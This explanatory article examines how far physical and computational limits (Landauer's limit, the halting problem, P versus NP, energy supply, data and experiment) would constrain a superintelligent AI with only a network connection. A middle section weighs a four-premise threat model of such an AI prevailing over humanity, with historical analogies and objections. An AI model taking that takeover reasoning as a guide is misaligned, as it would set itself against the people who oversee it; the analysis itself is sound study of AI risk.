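# What a very capable AI could and could not achieve from a computer alone: the limits set by physics, computation and information

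## What does it mean to say that intelligence has limits?

Superintelligence usually means an artificial system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, from proving theorems to planning a campaign. Such a system would still obey the laws of physics. People who study the subject disagree about how much that would limit it, especially if it had only a computer to work with. Some expect that enough thinking would let it work out new science, break codes and outmanoeuvre humanity from inside a data centre. Others expect it to be held back by calculations too long for any machine, facts nobody has measured, and experiments that take time however fast it thinks.

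The agent considered here is a program with a great deal of computing power. It can look up almost everything people have written down and digitised. It can also use its network connection to send messages, run code on other machines and read what others put online. It has no body, so it needs a person or a robot at the other end of the connection to pick up a test tube.

Writers differ on how capable they assume the program to be. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes a superintelligence that reliably beats groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that finishes perhaps ten times sooner. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) goes further and allows any amount of cognitive ability, memory and computing that physics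 permits. This second version is more useful for finding limits, because anything that agent cannot do is also impossible for a weaker one.

Part of the advantage would come from hardware alone. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), contains a rough calculation. A transistor can switch about a billion times a second, and a fast neuron fires about a hundred times a second. If the work of one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence, the machine can do the work of a million spikes a second, 10,000 times the neuron's pace. This calculation concerns what physics allows and doesn't explain how to build such a mind. Genewein and colleagues add that people can copy a program together with everything it has learned, and that the copies can pool their experience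 far faster than humans can by talking.

The idea that enough intelligence would amount to knowing everything is older than computers. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew all the forces of nature and the position of every object at one instant, and so could be certain of the past and the future. In Isaac Asimov's science fiction story "The Last Question" (1956), a computer keeps thinking until it can reverse the running-down of the universe. In the 2000s Yudkowsky argued that the power of intelligence could make AI dangerous, in essays such as *The Power of Intelligence* and *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide readership. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, which Sotala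 first drafted in 2016, examines what fundamental limits there are and how far above humans they lie. Replies in the 2020s put more weight on the limits. Heninger and Johnson argued that some tasks have low ceilings for any mind, and Genewein and colleagues, who take superintelligence seriously, state that it would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent".

### Bits, algorithms and growth rates

Much of the argument about limits is an argument about counting, and it needs three ideas from computer science.

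A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Each additional bit doubles the number of cases the answers can distinguish, so ten bits can distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, cases.

An algorithm is a procedure exact enough for a machine to follow. In the problem called 3SUM, for example, the task is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. A brute-force algorithm tries every trio, and the number of steps it takes grows like n³. Students learn a faster algorithm that takes about n² steps.

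The third idea is the growth rate, meaning how fast the work increases as the problem gets bigger. Both 3SUM algorithms run in polynomial time, which means their running time grows like a fixed power of n. Satisfiability is harder. The task is to decide whether n switches, each on or off, can be set to meet every condition on a list. Brute force has 2ⁿ settings to try, so the work grows exponentially, doubling with each extra switch.

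| n | n² | 2ⁿ | Time for 2ⁿ steps at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

A faster computer helps little when the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Suppose the problem is to find the right settings for n on/off switches. In the same amount of time, a computer a million times faster can handle a thousand times as many switches if the method takes n² steps, but only about 20 more switches if it takes 2ⁿ. With the 2ⁿ method, a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than a human can handle only about 13 more switches than the human can.

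A better algorithm can help enormously, and finding one takes intelligence. Genewein and colleagues point out that in nearly every serious domain, including chess, extra computing for brute-force search makes no real progress, and that the breakthroughs came from searching more cleverly. They also warn that the growth rates often describe the worst case, while approximate answers to ordinary cases can require little computing. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern similarly objects to the claim that growth rates will keep AI weak, because it ignores the extra resources an AI could bring and the large returns that a small edge in intelligence sometimes brings. A table like the one above can settle how one method performs on one problem, but it is much weaker evidence about an agent that is free to change the method or pick an easier problem that serves the same purpose.

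### Proved, conjectured and practical limits

People use "impossible" for at least three different situations, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

A proved limit follows from a theorem or a well-tested physical law, and it holds however intelligent the agent is. Suppose someone has picked one card out of a thousand and will answer only yes or no. No player, however intelligent, can be sure of identifying the card with nine questions, because nine answers can come out in only 2⁹ = 512 ways, so at least two cards must produce the same answers. Ten questions are enough. The speed of light is also a proved limit, based on physical law rather than a theorem.

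A conjectured limit is one that experts believe exists but nobody has proved, such as P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Satisfiability is in NP because an algorithm can quickly check whether given values of the variables satisfy the formula. Most computer scientists think that some problems in NP are not in P, but the question was still open according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (28 November 2026).

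Other conjectured limits were disproved in the autumn of 2026. For decades nobody could solve 3SUM in substantially fewer than n² steps, and researchers came to treat this as a fixed limit and built other results on it. Then *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, discovered the underlying algorithm. The same month, two papers refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that satisfiability with three switches to a condition needs fully exponential time. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, have since adopted a weaker conjecture from 1990, which they consider still plausible. It rules out a running time of 2 to the power n^0.99, for instance, but allows some methods a little faster than 2ⁿ.

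A conjectured limit can also be proved. The News International reported that on 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a paper giving an AI model's proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. The two proofs take different routes, and Anthropic's model also wrote a formal version of its proof that a computer can check. Any statement that a computation is "believed impossible" should therefore include a date.

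Practical limits come from present equipment, money, time or institutions, and they change over time. The price of computing is one such limit. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. If it kept falling fourfold a year, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years.

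Disproving a conjectured limit may leave the practical limit in place. On a list of a billion numbers, the improvement from n² to n^1.9992 saves less than two per cent of the steps, before counting the new method's overheads. The satisfiability results are even further from practical use. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) shows that, for a related counting problem, the new approach provably overtakes the best older one at about 2¹⁰¹⁶ conditions, down from an earlier figure of 2⁶⁸³⁶⁴. The lower figure is roughly 10³⁰⁶, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The threshold may well fall further, but the guarantee has no practical use now.

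### Headroom

How much a limit matters to people depends mainly on headroom, the distance between the best human performance at a task and the best that any agent could reach. Heninger and Johnson describe two ways for headroom to be small. The task may be so easy that humans already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe. Or it may be so hard that even a superintelligence would do badly, as with forecasting the weather on a particular day months ahead, which is so hard because of chaos, the rapid growth of tiny errors.

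A limit on AI protects people only if it is close to what they can already do. The speed of light limits how fast a car can go, but it is far too high to make cars safe for pedestrians. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of Heninger and Johnson's essay *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one reader complained that the essay merged two separate questions. The reader imagined an AI that could do whatever ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious humans could do, working together at a hundred times normal speed. That AI would not be omniscient, but it would be far beyond any human institution. The complaint is partly fair, although Heninger and Johnson do grant that many tasks leave ample room for improvement. Proof that an AI would not be omnipotent is no evidence that it would not be dangerous until someone shows that the limits are low on the tasks that would do the harm.

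Genewein and colleagues start from the fundamental limits and meet the same difficulty. They list limits ranging from the speed of light to problems that provably no program can solve, but acknowledge that it is hard to tell from the list whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate. Working out how a general limit constrains a particular feat requires calculations specific to that feat.

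Headroom also depends on the best possible agent, and the agents people build may stall well below that level. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a study of AI systems that improve themselves, separates the limits of intelligence itself from several lower ones. Silicon chips may reach their limit far below what physics allows, neural networks may use the chips inefficiently, and the training data may lack what the system needs to know. The paper notes that discussions of self-improvement sometimes assume without argument that the process would stop only at the highest of these limits. A low limit on neural networks would support a sceptic's case, but it would be a practical limit that another design might get past.

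### The disputed argument

The case for believing that a superintelligence could do nearly anything from a computer comes down to four premises:

1. There is a great deal of headroom in thinking.
2. Thinking can take the place of most data and experiment.
3. An agent can carry out the results from a computer.
4. All this is enough to prevail over humans.

Few people defend the argument in exactly this form. Each premise is a matter of degree, and one can be false while the others are true. Premise 2 might be false for particle physics but true for software, where a program can run its own tests. Premise 2 might not need to hold if a dangerous plan required only published knowledge.

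The first premise has the best evidence. *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that in September 2026, 10,000 AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, showing that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. If every agent ran throughout, they spent about a century of agent time in under four days on a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. But mathematics is the most favourable case, because a proof needs no laboratory. How far the premise extends depends on how much computing the laws of physics allow and on which problems no program can solve. Whether strong encryption would hold is a demanding test of the premise, because cryptographers design codes so that cleverness helps an attacker as little as possible.

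Sceptics mostly dispute premise 2. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that extra reasoning brings diminishing returns in real-world domains, and that gathering useful data takes people, sensors, microscopes and telescopes, which no isolated AI could replace however much computing it had. The blogger reggieraye gives a more exact reason in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*: no amount of observation alone can distinguish between certain causal structures. For example, records may show that people who take a pill live longer. The pill may be prolonging their lives, or healthier people may be more likely to take it. If the records leave out how healthy people were to begin with, someone has to run a trial to find out whether the pill works. Yudkowsky's story "That Alien Message" (2008) rests on the opposing intuition, that humans extract only a tiny part of what their data contain.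 The dispute would be easier to settle if we knew how much an ideal reasoner can infer from very little data, whether thought alone could find new physics, how far ahead anyone can predict, and which experiments a calculation can replace.

The test for premise 3 is what an agent can get done in the world through a network connection. Genewein and colleagues say that an AI's interfaces to the world will matter greatly, but they leave robotics out of their forecast.

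The last premise is that capability brings power, and the evidence for it so far is mostly historical analogy. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement cites the Spanish conquistadors, who won dominance with fairly small advantages in technology and planning. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's notes on Bostrom's book, quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who called the idea that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power an unsupported assumption. The premise has to hold even when the AI's opponents start with the money, weapons, land and legal authority, and can switch off the electricity.

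## How much computing do the laws of physics allow?

A computer is a physical object, so physics limits how fast it can run and how much it can store, and sets a minimum on how much heat it gives off. Present machines are so far from nearly all of these limits that chip designers can ignore them. In 2026, AI is held back by practical limits, such as the wait for a connection to the electricity grid.

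### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information produces heat. At temperature T, erasing one bit releases at least

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature (300 kelvin) this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the Landauer limit. It is the usual starting point for pricing an attempt to try every key of a cipher.

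Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) explains why resetting a bit can produce heat. The laws of motion never merge two different states of an isolated system into one. So when a computer resets a bit to 0, the information about whether it was a 0 or a 1 must survive somewhere. Either the computer has moved it to another bit, or it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

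Many ordinary operations erase information. AND takes two bits and gives 1 only if both are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, erases nothing because the output reveals the input. Only operations that lose information must give off at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann speculated, wrongly, that every logical operation must do so.

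Still, there is in principle no minimum energy for a computation. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a machine can carry out any computation using only reversible steps. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Those two come out unchanged, so no information is lost. A machine made of such gates could draw energy from a battery for each step and return it afterwards.

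In practice it is hard to get energy loss near zero. A reversible machine can't discard its intermediate results, so it has to store them or run its steps backwards to clear them, which takes extra memory and time. Ordinary chips discharge their transistors quickly and lose most of the stored energy as heat. To recover that energy, a reversible machine has to move electric charge gradually, which makes it slower. Correcting a random error also means discarding a bit, which dissipates at least the Landauer limit. Lloyd reports that engineers have built reversible circuits that waste considerably less energy than ordinary ones, but the chips that run today's AI don't work this way.

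### Limits on speed and memory

Quantum mechanics sets a separate limit on speed. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a state that a measurement can reliably distinguish from the old one. (ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.) Flipping a bit is such a change, so a computer can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, or about 6 × 10³³ for each joule. The machine must contain this energy but need not use it up. Splitting the work among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each processor then has less energy and runs more slowly.

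Lloyd applied this theorem to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. By Einstein's formula E = mc², a kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. If all of that energy went into computing, the laptop could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

The Bekenstein bound limits memory. A sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light. For a kilogram in a litre, the formula gives about 10⁴² bits. The bound rests on the theory of black holes, which nobody has been able to test directly on this point. Lloyd's estimate for the laptop is far lower, about 2 × 10³¹ bits, because it counts only the states that hot radiation with the same energy could occupy. A black hole would reach the bound exactly, but a one-kilogram black hole is so small that it could hold only about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits.

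The ultimate laptop is not a design for a real computer. To reach these figures, it would have to turn all its matter into energy, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Cooling it would also be practically impossible, because even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

Lloyd's more modest machine keeps its matter intact, stores one bit on each atomic nucleus, and reaches about 10⁴⁰ operations a second per kilogram. If every operation erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts of heat, more than a hundred times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. So the machine would have to be almost perfectly reversible. Any computer that erases bits as it goes would be limited by its energy supply long before it reached the quantum speed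 limit.

### Distance and delay

No signal travels faster than light, and this already affects computers. Light covers only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022 (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*). So chips at opposite ends of a room can't work in lockstep.

The delay is much longer across a planet. The far side of the Earth is about 20,000 kilometres away along the surface, so a message takes at least 67 milliseconds to get there, or about 100 in optical fibre, where light travels more slowly. An H100 completes about 120 million clock cycles in 67 milliseconds. To a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than a human, that delay would feel like 11 minutes, and the wait for a reply to a question would feel like 22.

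In such a mind, each site would have to think alone for a long time, relative to its speed of thought, before sending its conclusions to the others. This delay is a serious handicap when every step needs the result of the step before and the information is scattered around the world, but it matters very little when thousands of copies each try a different approach to a problem. A planet-wide mind could also reduce the handicap by thinking more slowly. Signals take roughly a hundredth of a second to cross a human brain, so at human speed the planetary delay would be only several times longer than the delay within a brain. The speed of light limits how large and fast a closely connected mind can be, but it does not limit the total amount of thinking in the same way.

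### What a gigawatt buys

A large nuclear reactor produces about a gigawatt. At the Landauer limit and room temperature, that is enough power to erase about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second.

Today's chips do much less computing with the same power. Based on Ho and colleagues' figures, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² arithmetic operations per joule on 16-bit numbers. A gigawatt would therefore power about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second, before allowing for cooling. Each operation uses enough energy to erase 250 million bits at the Landauer limit.

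That comparison makes the chip look somewhat less efficient than it is, because one multiplication involves many bit erasures. Ho and colleagues estimate that an efficient chip would need 30 to 3,000 transistor switches to multiply two 4-bit numbers. The number of switches grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit multiplication would take about 480 to 48,000. If each switch erases one bit, the H100 uses between 5,000 and 500,000 times the theoretical minimum energy.

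Ho and colleagues also estimated how much of this gap could be closed with CMOS, the standard way of building circuits from silicon transistors. They added the energy needed to switch the transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them, and found that leaking current would make little difference. A transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the Landauer limit to hold a bit reliably. The energy used by the wires is hard to reduce, because the charge they need per centimetre at a given voltage has hardly changed since 2007. Further savings have to come mainly from shorter wires and lower voltages.

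Running the calculation many times with different plausible values gave a central estimate of about 200 times the H100's efficiency. The uncertainty is large, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times.

| | 16-bit operations per joule | Operations per second from one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| Central estimate of the CMOS ceiling | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 2.9 × 10²³ |
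| Landauer limit, at 480 to 48,000 erasures per operation | 7 × 10¹⁵ to 7 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁶ |

The energy efficiency of AI chips has recently doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, chips made in late 2026 would be two or three times as efficient as the H100, and CMOS would reach the central estimate in the early 2040s. But this is a practical limit on one technology. The estimate does not cover reversible circuits, optical connections, analogue computing or chips that combine memory with processing, any of which might exceed that limit.

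### The limits that bind now

Electricity still costs much less than the chip it powers. Ho and colleagues calculated that the electricity to run an H100 for five years would cost about $3,000 at American industrial prices, when the chip cost $30,000. The difficulty is getting enough power to one place quickly.

In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the International Energy Agency expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by the end of the decade, double the present amount (Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). That is an average of about 114 gigawatts. The agency also warns that the rapid expansion is straining grids and disrupting the supply of equipment.

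Much of the new demand comes from very large sites. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, puts the projected capacity of 93 large AI sites at around 50 gigawatts, and identifies power grids rather than AI chips as the real bottleneck. Fifty gigawatts is roughly Britain's peak demand, according to 东方财富网's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese financial site's report on the International Energy Agency's outlook. According to the same report, the planned data centres in some of the main growth markets would together need more power than those markets' present peak demand. Hardware is also short, including memory, power equipment and chip-packaging capacity.

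Money and time can loosen all of these limits, which are far tighter than the physical ones. They still matter a great deal to an AI that has only a computer. It might design a better electrical transformer or a better chip in an afternoon, but people would have to manufacture, ship and install it. In the short run, such an AI has to use the machines that people have already built.

### Better algorithms

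It can, however, use those machines better. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, so his statement draws on training records that outsiders don't have. Most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. At the H100's peak efficiency, one gigawatt could supply the energy for 10²⁶ operations in about 20 hours. Real training runs are well below peak efficiency and would need a few times more energy, but that is still little compared with what the sites now planned could supply.

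The word "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more. backslashN relays a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first.

Some of the gains have come from those later stages. A language model first learns to predict text, during pretraining, and then practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining. Their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities still rose from 130 to 133 to 140. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index, while GPT-4.5 scored 137 despite a better pretraining result. The testers used different settings for different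 models, so small gaps mean little, but the larger ones are hard to explain by pretraining alone.

AI still needs hardware even as its algorithms improve. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses improvements that help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In an invented example, a new design makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. Part of what looks like progress in algorithms may therefore depend on growth in hardware. Davidson guesses that this effect is small, given how AI companies probably measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question. Researchers also need computers to find and test new algorithms, and Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

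Even so, a limit on hardware is a poor guide to the limit on capability. Physics limits how many operations a joule of energy can power, but no known physical law determines how many operations a given piece of thinking requires. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

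### The human brain as a yardstick

The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, while an H100 GPU uses up to 700 watts. Human-level intelligence is therefore possible on very little power. Anyone who thinks physics rules it out for machines has to explain what brains do that no machine could.

The brain is not close to the physical limits either. It has something like 10¹⁴ connections between neurons. If each connection passes on a signal about once a second, the brain uses about 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per signal, or some 70 million times the Landauer limit. The true margin is smaller, because a signal between neurons does more than erase one bit and some of the energy only keeps the cells alive, but it would have to be millions of times smaller for the brain to be near the limit. The brain also had to evolve to fit inside a skull and run on food, restrictions that don't apply to a data centre.

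More computing might make minds faster or more numerous without making them much cleverer, and we can't work out from these bounds how much each extra operation would add to intelligence. But very large numbers of human-level machines would fit well within the bounds. If engineers ever matched the brain's efficiency, the 50 gigawatts planned for large AI sites could run 2.5 billion minds. If each mind needed a thousand times the brain's power, the same sites could still run 2.5 million.

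## Which problems are beyond any program, and which would only take too long?

Mathematicians proved in the 1930s that some questions have answers no program can reliably work out, however much computing power it has. For a much larger group of problems, a program exists but would take longer than the age of the universe on a large input. For most of these problems, nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible, and in the autumn of 2026 AI models found faster methods for several of them.

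### The halting problem

A program could test the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. If every one of them is such a sum, as Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742, the program will run forever. A tool that could always determine whether a program will stop could therefore settle Goldbach's conjecture without any number theory.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no such tool can exist. Suppose someone has written a program H that takes the text of any program and an input, and always reports correctly whether the program would stop on that input. A second programmer uses H to build a program D, which takes the text of a program and checks whether that program would stop when given its own text. D loops forever if H reports that the program would stop, and otherwise stops at once.

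When D runs on its own text, it loops if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will loop. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist. The argument doesn't depend on how H works or how long it takes, so it applies to a superintelligence as well as to any other program.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack, such as whether it ever outputs the number 7. No program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. The proof turns a tester for the property into a tester for halting. To find out whether a program P stops, one can write a new program that runs P silently and then outputs 7. The new program outputs 7 exactly when P stops, so a program that could always test for the 7 could solve the halting problem.

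Proof has a similar limit. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, shows that if a program can list the axioms of a theory, and the theory is consistent and strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, then some statement about whole numbers can be neither proved nor refuted in it. The halting problem shows why, at least for axioms that lead only to true statements. If such axioms could settle, for every program, whether it stops, a machine could go through all possible proofs in order of length until it found one that settled the case for a given program. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

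These theorems show only that no single method works in every case. People can still settle many individual cases. Turing machines, the simplest model computers, have a fixed number of internal states. In 2024 an online group of mostly amateur researchers finished working out which of the about 17 trillion possible machines with five states and two symbols ever stop when they start on a blank tape. The theorems also allow a tester that sometimes answers "don't know". Engineers who need to be sure of a program usually write it in a way that makes a proof possible, and reject it if they can't find one.

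The same theorems apply to people. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that Gödel's theorem does not limit human mathematicians, because they can see that the unprovable statement is true. But they can see this only if they already trust that the axioms are consistent, and a machine can add that assumption too. Uncomputability therefore gives humans no advantage over an AI. If anything, it makes an AI harder for people to check, because no test can determine for every possible program whether it would ever do a particular harmful thing.

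AI has since added to the list of problems proven to be beyond any program. By 1970 mathematicians had shown that no program can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the same is true when fractions are allowed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), called the question about fractions arguably the biggest open problem in the theory of what programs can compute.

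### Easy to check, hard to find

Most tasks that people care about are computable, and the difficulty is how long they take. Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Suppose the head of Facebook asks an employee to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, because 300 people form only 44,850 pairs. Finding one is hard because a network of three billion users would contain more than 10²²²⁸ groups of 300, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all.

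The general version of this task, with groups of any size, is in NP, because a program can check a proposed group in polynomial time. It is also NP-complete, which means every other problem in NP can be translated into it without much growth in size. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP.

Such a translation can be simple. One example is colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. Each country gets three switches, one per colour, and at least one of them must be on. For each pair of neighbours and each colour, the two switches for that colour must not both be on. A map of 50 countries becomes a satisfiability problem with 150 switches, and any setting that meets all the conditions gives a valid colouring. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently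 showed that every problem in NP has a translation of this kind, because the steps of the checking program can be written as conditions on switches. Fortnow puts the number of problems now known to be equivalent in the tens of thousands.

Most experts believe that P ≠ NP, though nobody can prove it. Gasarch gave his reasons for believing it in a note that he wrote around 2024 and published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). One reason is that many people have looked for a fast algorithm and failed. The other, which he finds more persuasive, is that a single success would make every problem in NP easy, including many that look nothing like one another.

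### Ways around a hard problem

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every fast algorithm must fail on some inputs, but those inputs may not come up in practice. SAT solvers routinely handle satisfiability problems from chip design, even when the problems have very large numbers of switches. The usual method, conflict-driven clause learning, sets switches one at a time and works out which other settings each choice forces. When it reaches a contradiction, it finds the combination of choices responsible, adds a condition that forbids that combination, and goes back to an earlier choice. The new condition can rule out an enormous number of settings that brute force would have tried separately.

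The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, is similar. Checking every route would take too long beyond a few dozen cities, yet in 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points on a circuit board and proved it was the shortest. In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Fortnow tells students that NP-completeness used to be a reason to give up and is now a reason to try other approaches.

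Another approach is to accept an imperfect answer. Suppose each condition in a satisfiability problem involves three different switches, and is met if at least one of them is in the right position. If you set each switch by tossing a coin, a given condition fails one time in eight, so on average you meet seven-eighths of the conditions. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that, even when some setting meets every condition, guaranteeing noticeably more than seven-eighths is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. So unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a much better result than coin tosses give on average, whoever designs it. This limit applies to guarantees, which have to cover the worst inputs, so a SAT solver can still do far better on the problems engineers bring to it.

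A hard problem can become easy when one feature of it is small. Suppose some of a company's 10,000 employees can't work together, and the manager wants to know whether moving 20 people to another office would separate every quarrelling pair. For any such pair, one of the two has to move, so a program can try each option in turn, then do the same for a remaining pair. After 20 moves, each branch of the search has either succeeded or failed, so the program explores at most 2²⁰ branches, about a million, however large the company is. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij, in *Computational complexity for hype immunity* (2026), describes this property, fixed-parameter tractability, as a more lenient standard than polynomial time. The running time may grow very quickly with the small number, as long as it grows like a fixed power of the size of the rest of the input.

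Sometimes nobody needs to solve the problem. A delivery company that can't find the shortest route can open another depot or let customers collect their own parcels.

### Does hardness protect people?

Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* is the main statement of the view that computational complexity doesn't prevent AI from having large effects. It responds to the argument that AI would change little because, on exponentially hard problems, even a huge increase in computing power makes only slightly larger cases solvable.

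Gwern replies that hardness theorems hold only under conditions that real tasks often don't meet, such as the need for an exact answer in the worst case. Even where the theorems hold, an AI could use more computing power and run many copies of itself, and a small advantage on each task can compound. For example, a player who wins 55 per cent of single games would win a match of 101 games about 84 per cent of the time, and a match of 1,001 games more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Gwern thinks any one of these replies is enough to defeat the argument from complexity.

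This seems right, but it shows only that the theorems don't keep AI weak, not how strong AI will be. Van Rooij uses the same theory effectively to guard against exaggerated claims about AI. Anyone who promises a fast, exact and general solution to an NP-complete problem is claiming that P = NP. But van Rooij also points out that if thinking is a form of computation, whatever human minds do must be tractable. Complexity theory therefore gives no reason to think a machine couldn't do the same things, though finding the right machine might still be hard.

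Computational hardness protects people best when they can choose the problem. A cryptographer picks one that seems hard on nearly every input and for which approximate answers are useless, and the attacker can't substitute an easier one. Some problems that arise in nature, including certain calculations about molecules, are difficult in the same way.

### How Lean checks a proof

Most of the results of autumn 2026 came with a proof that a computer had checked, usually in a language called Lean. The author, human or AI, writes the theorem and every step of its proof in Lean. A small program then checks that each step follows from earlier steps or from a few basic axioms. A user can type "sorry" in place of a missing step, so a complete proof must not contain that word. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a proof of the theorem, written by Claude in about eleven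 days. The proof has no gaps and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

Gasarch explains in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that the main risk with a Lean check is that someone can translate the theorem into Lean wrongly, so that the computer checks a proof of a different statement. A person can guard against this by reading the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof. Lean lets people trust a proof long before anybody understands it, and in October 2026 mathematicians suddenly had hundreds of such proofs to read.

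### October 2026: three conjectures refuted and one proved

The hypotheses about 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths were the first to be disproved. The shortest-paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network of n points. The textbook method takes about n³ steps, and researchers believed that no method could reduce the exponent. Alman and Vassilevska Williams reduced it to 2.9995, using an algorithm of Claude's that also reduced the exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992. On a network of a million points, this saves less than one per cent of the steps, before counting overheads.

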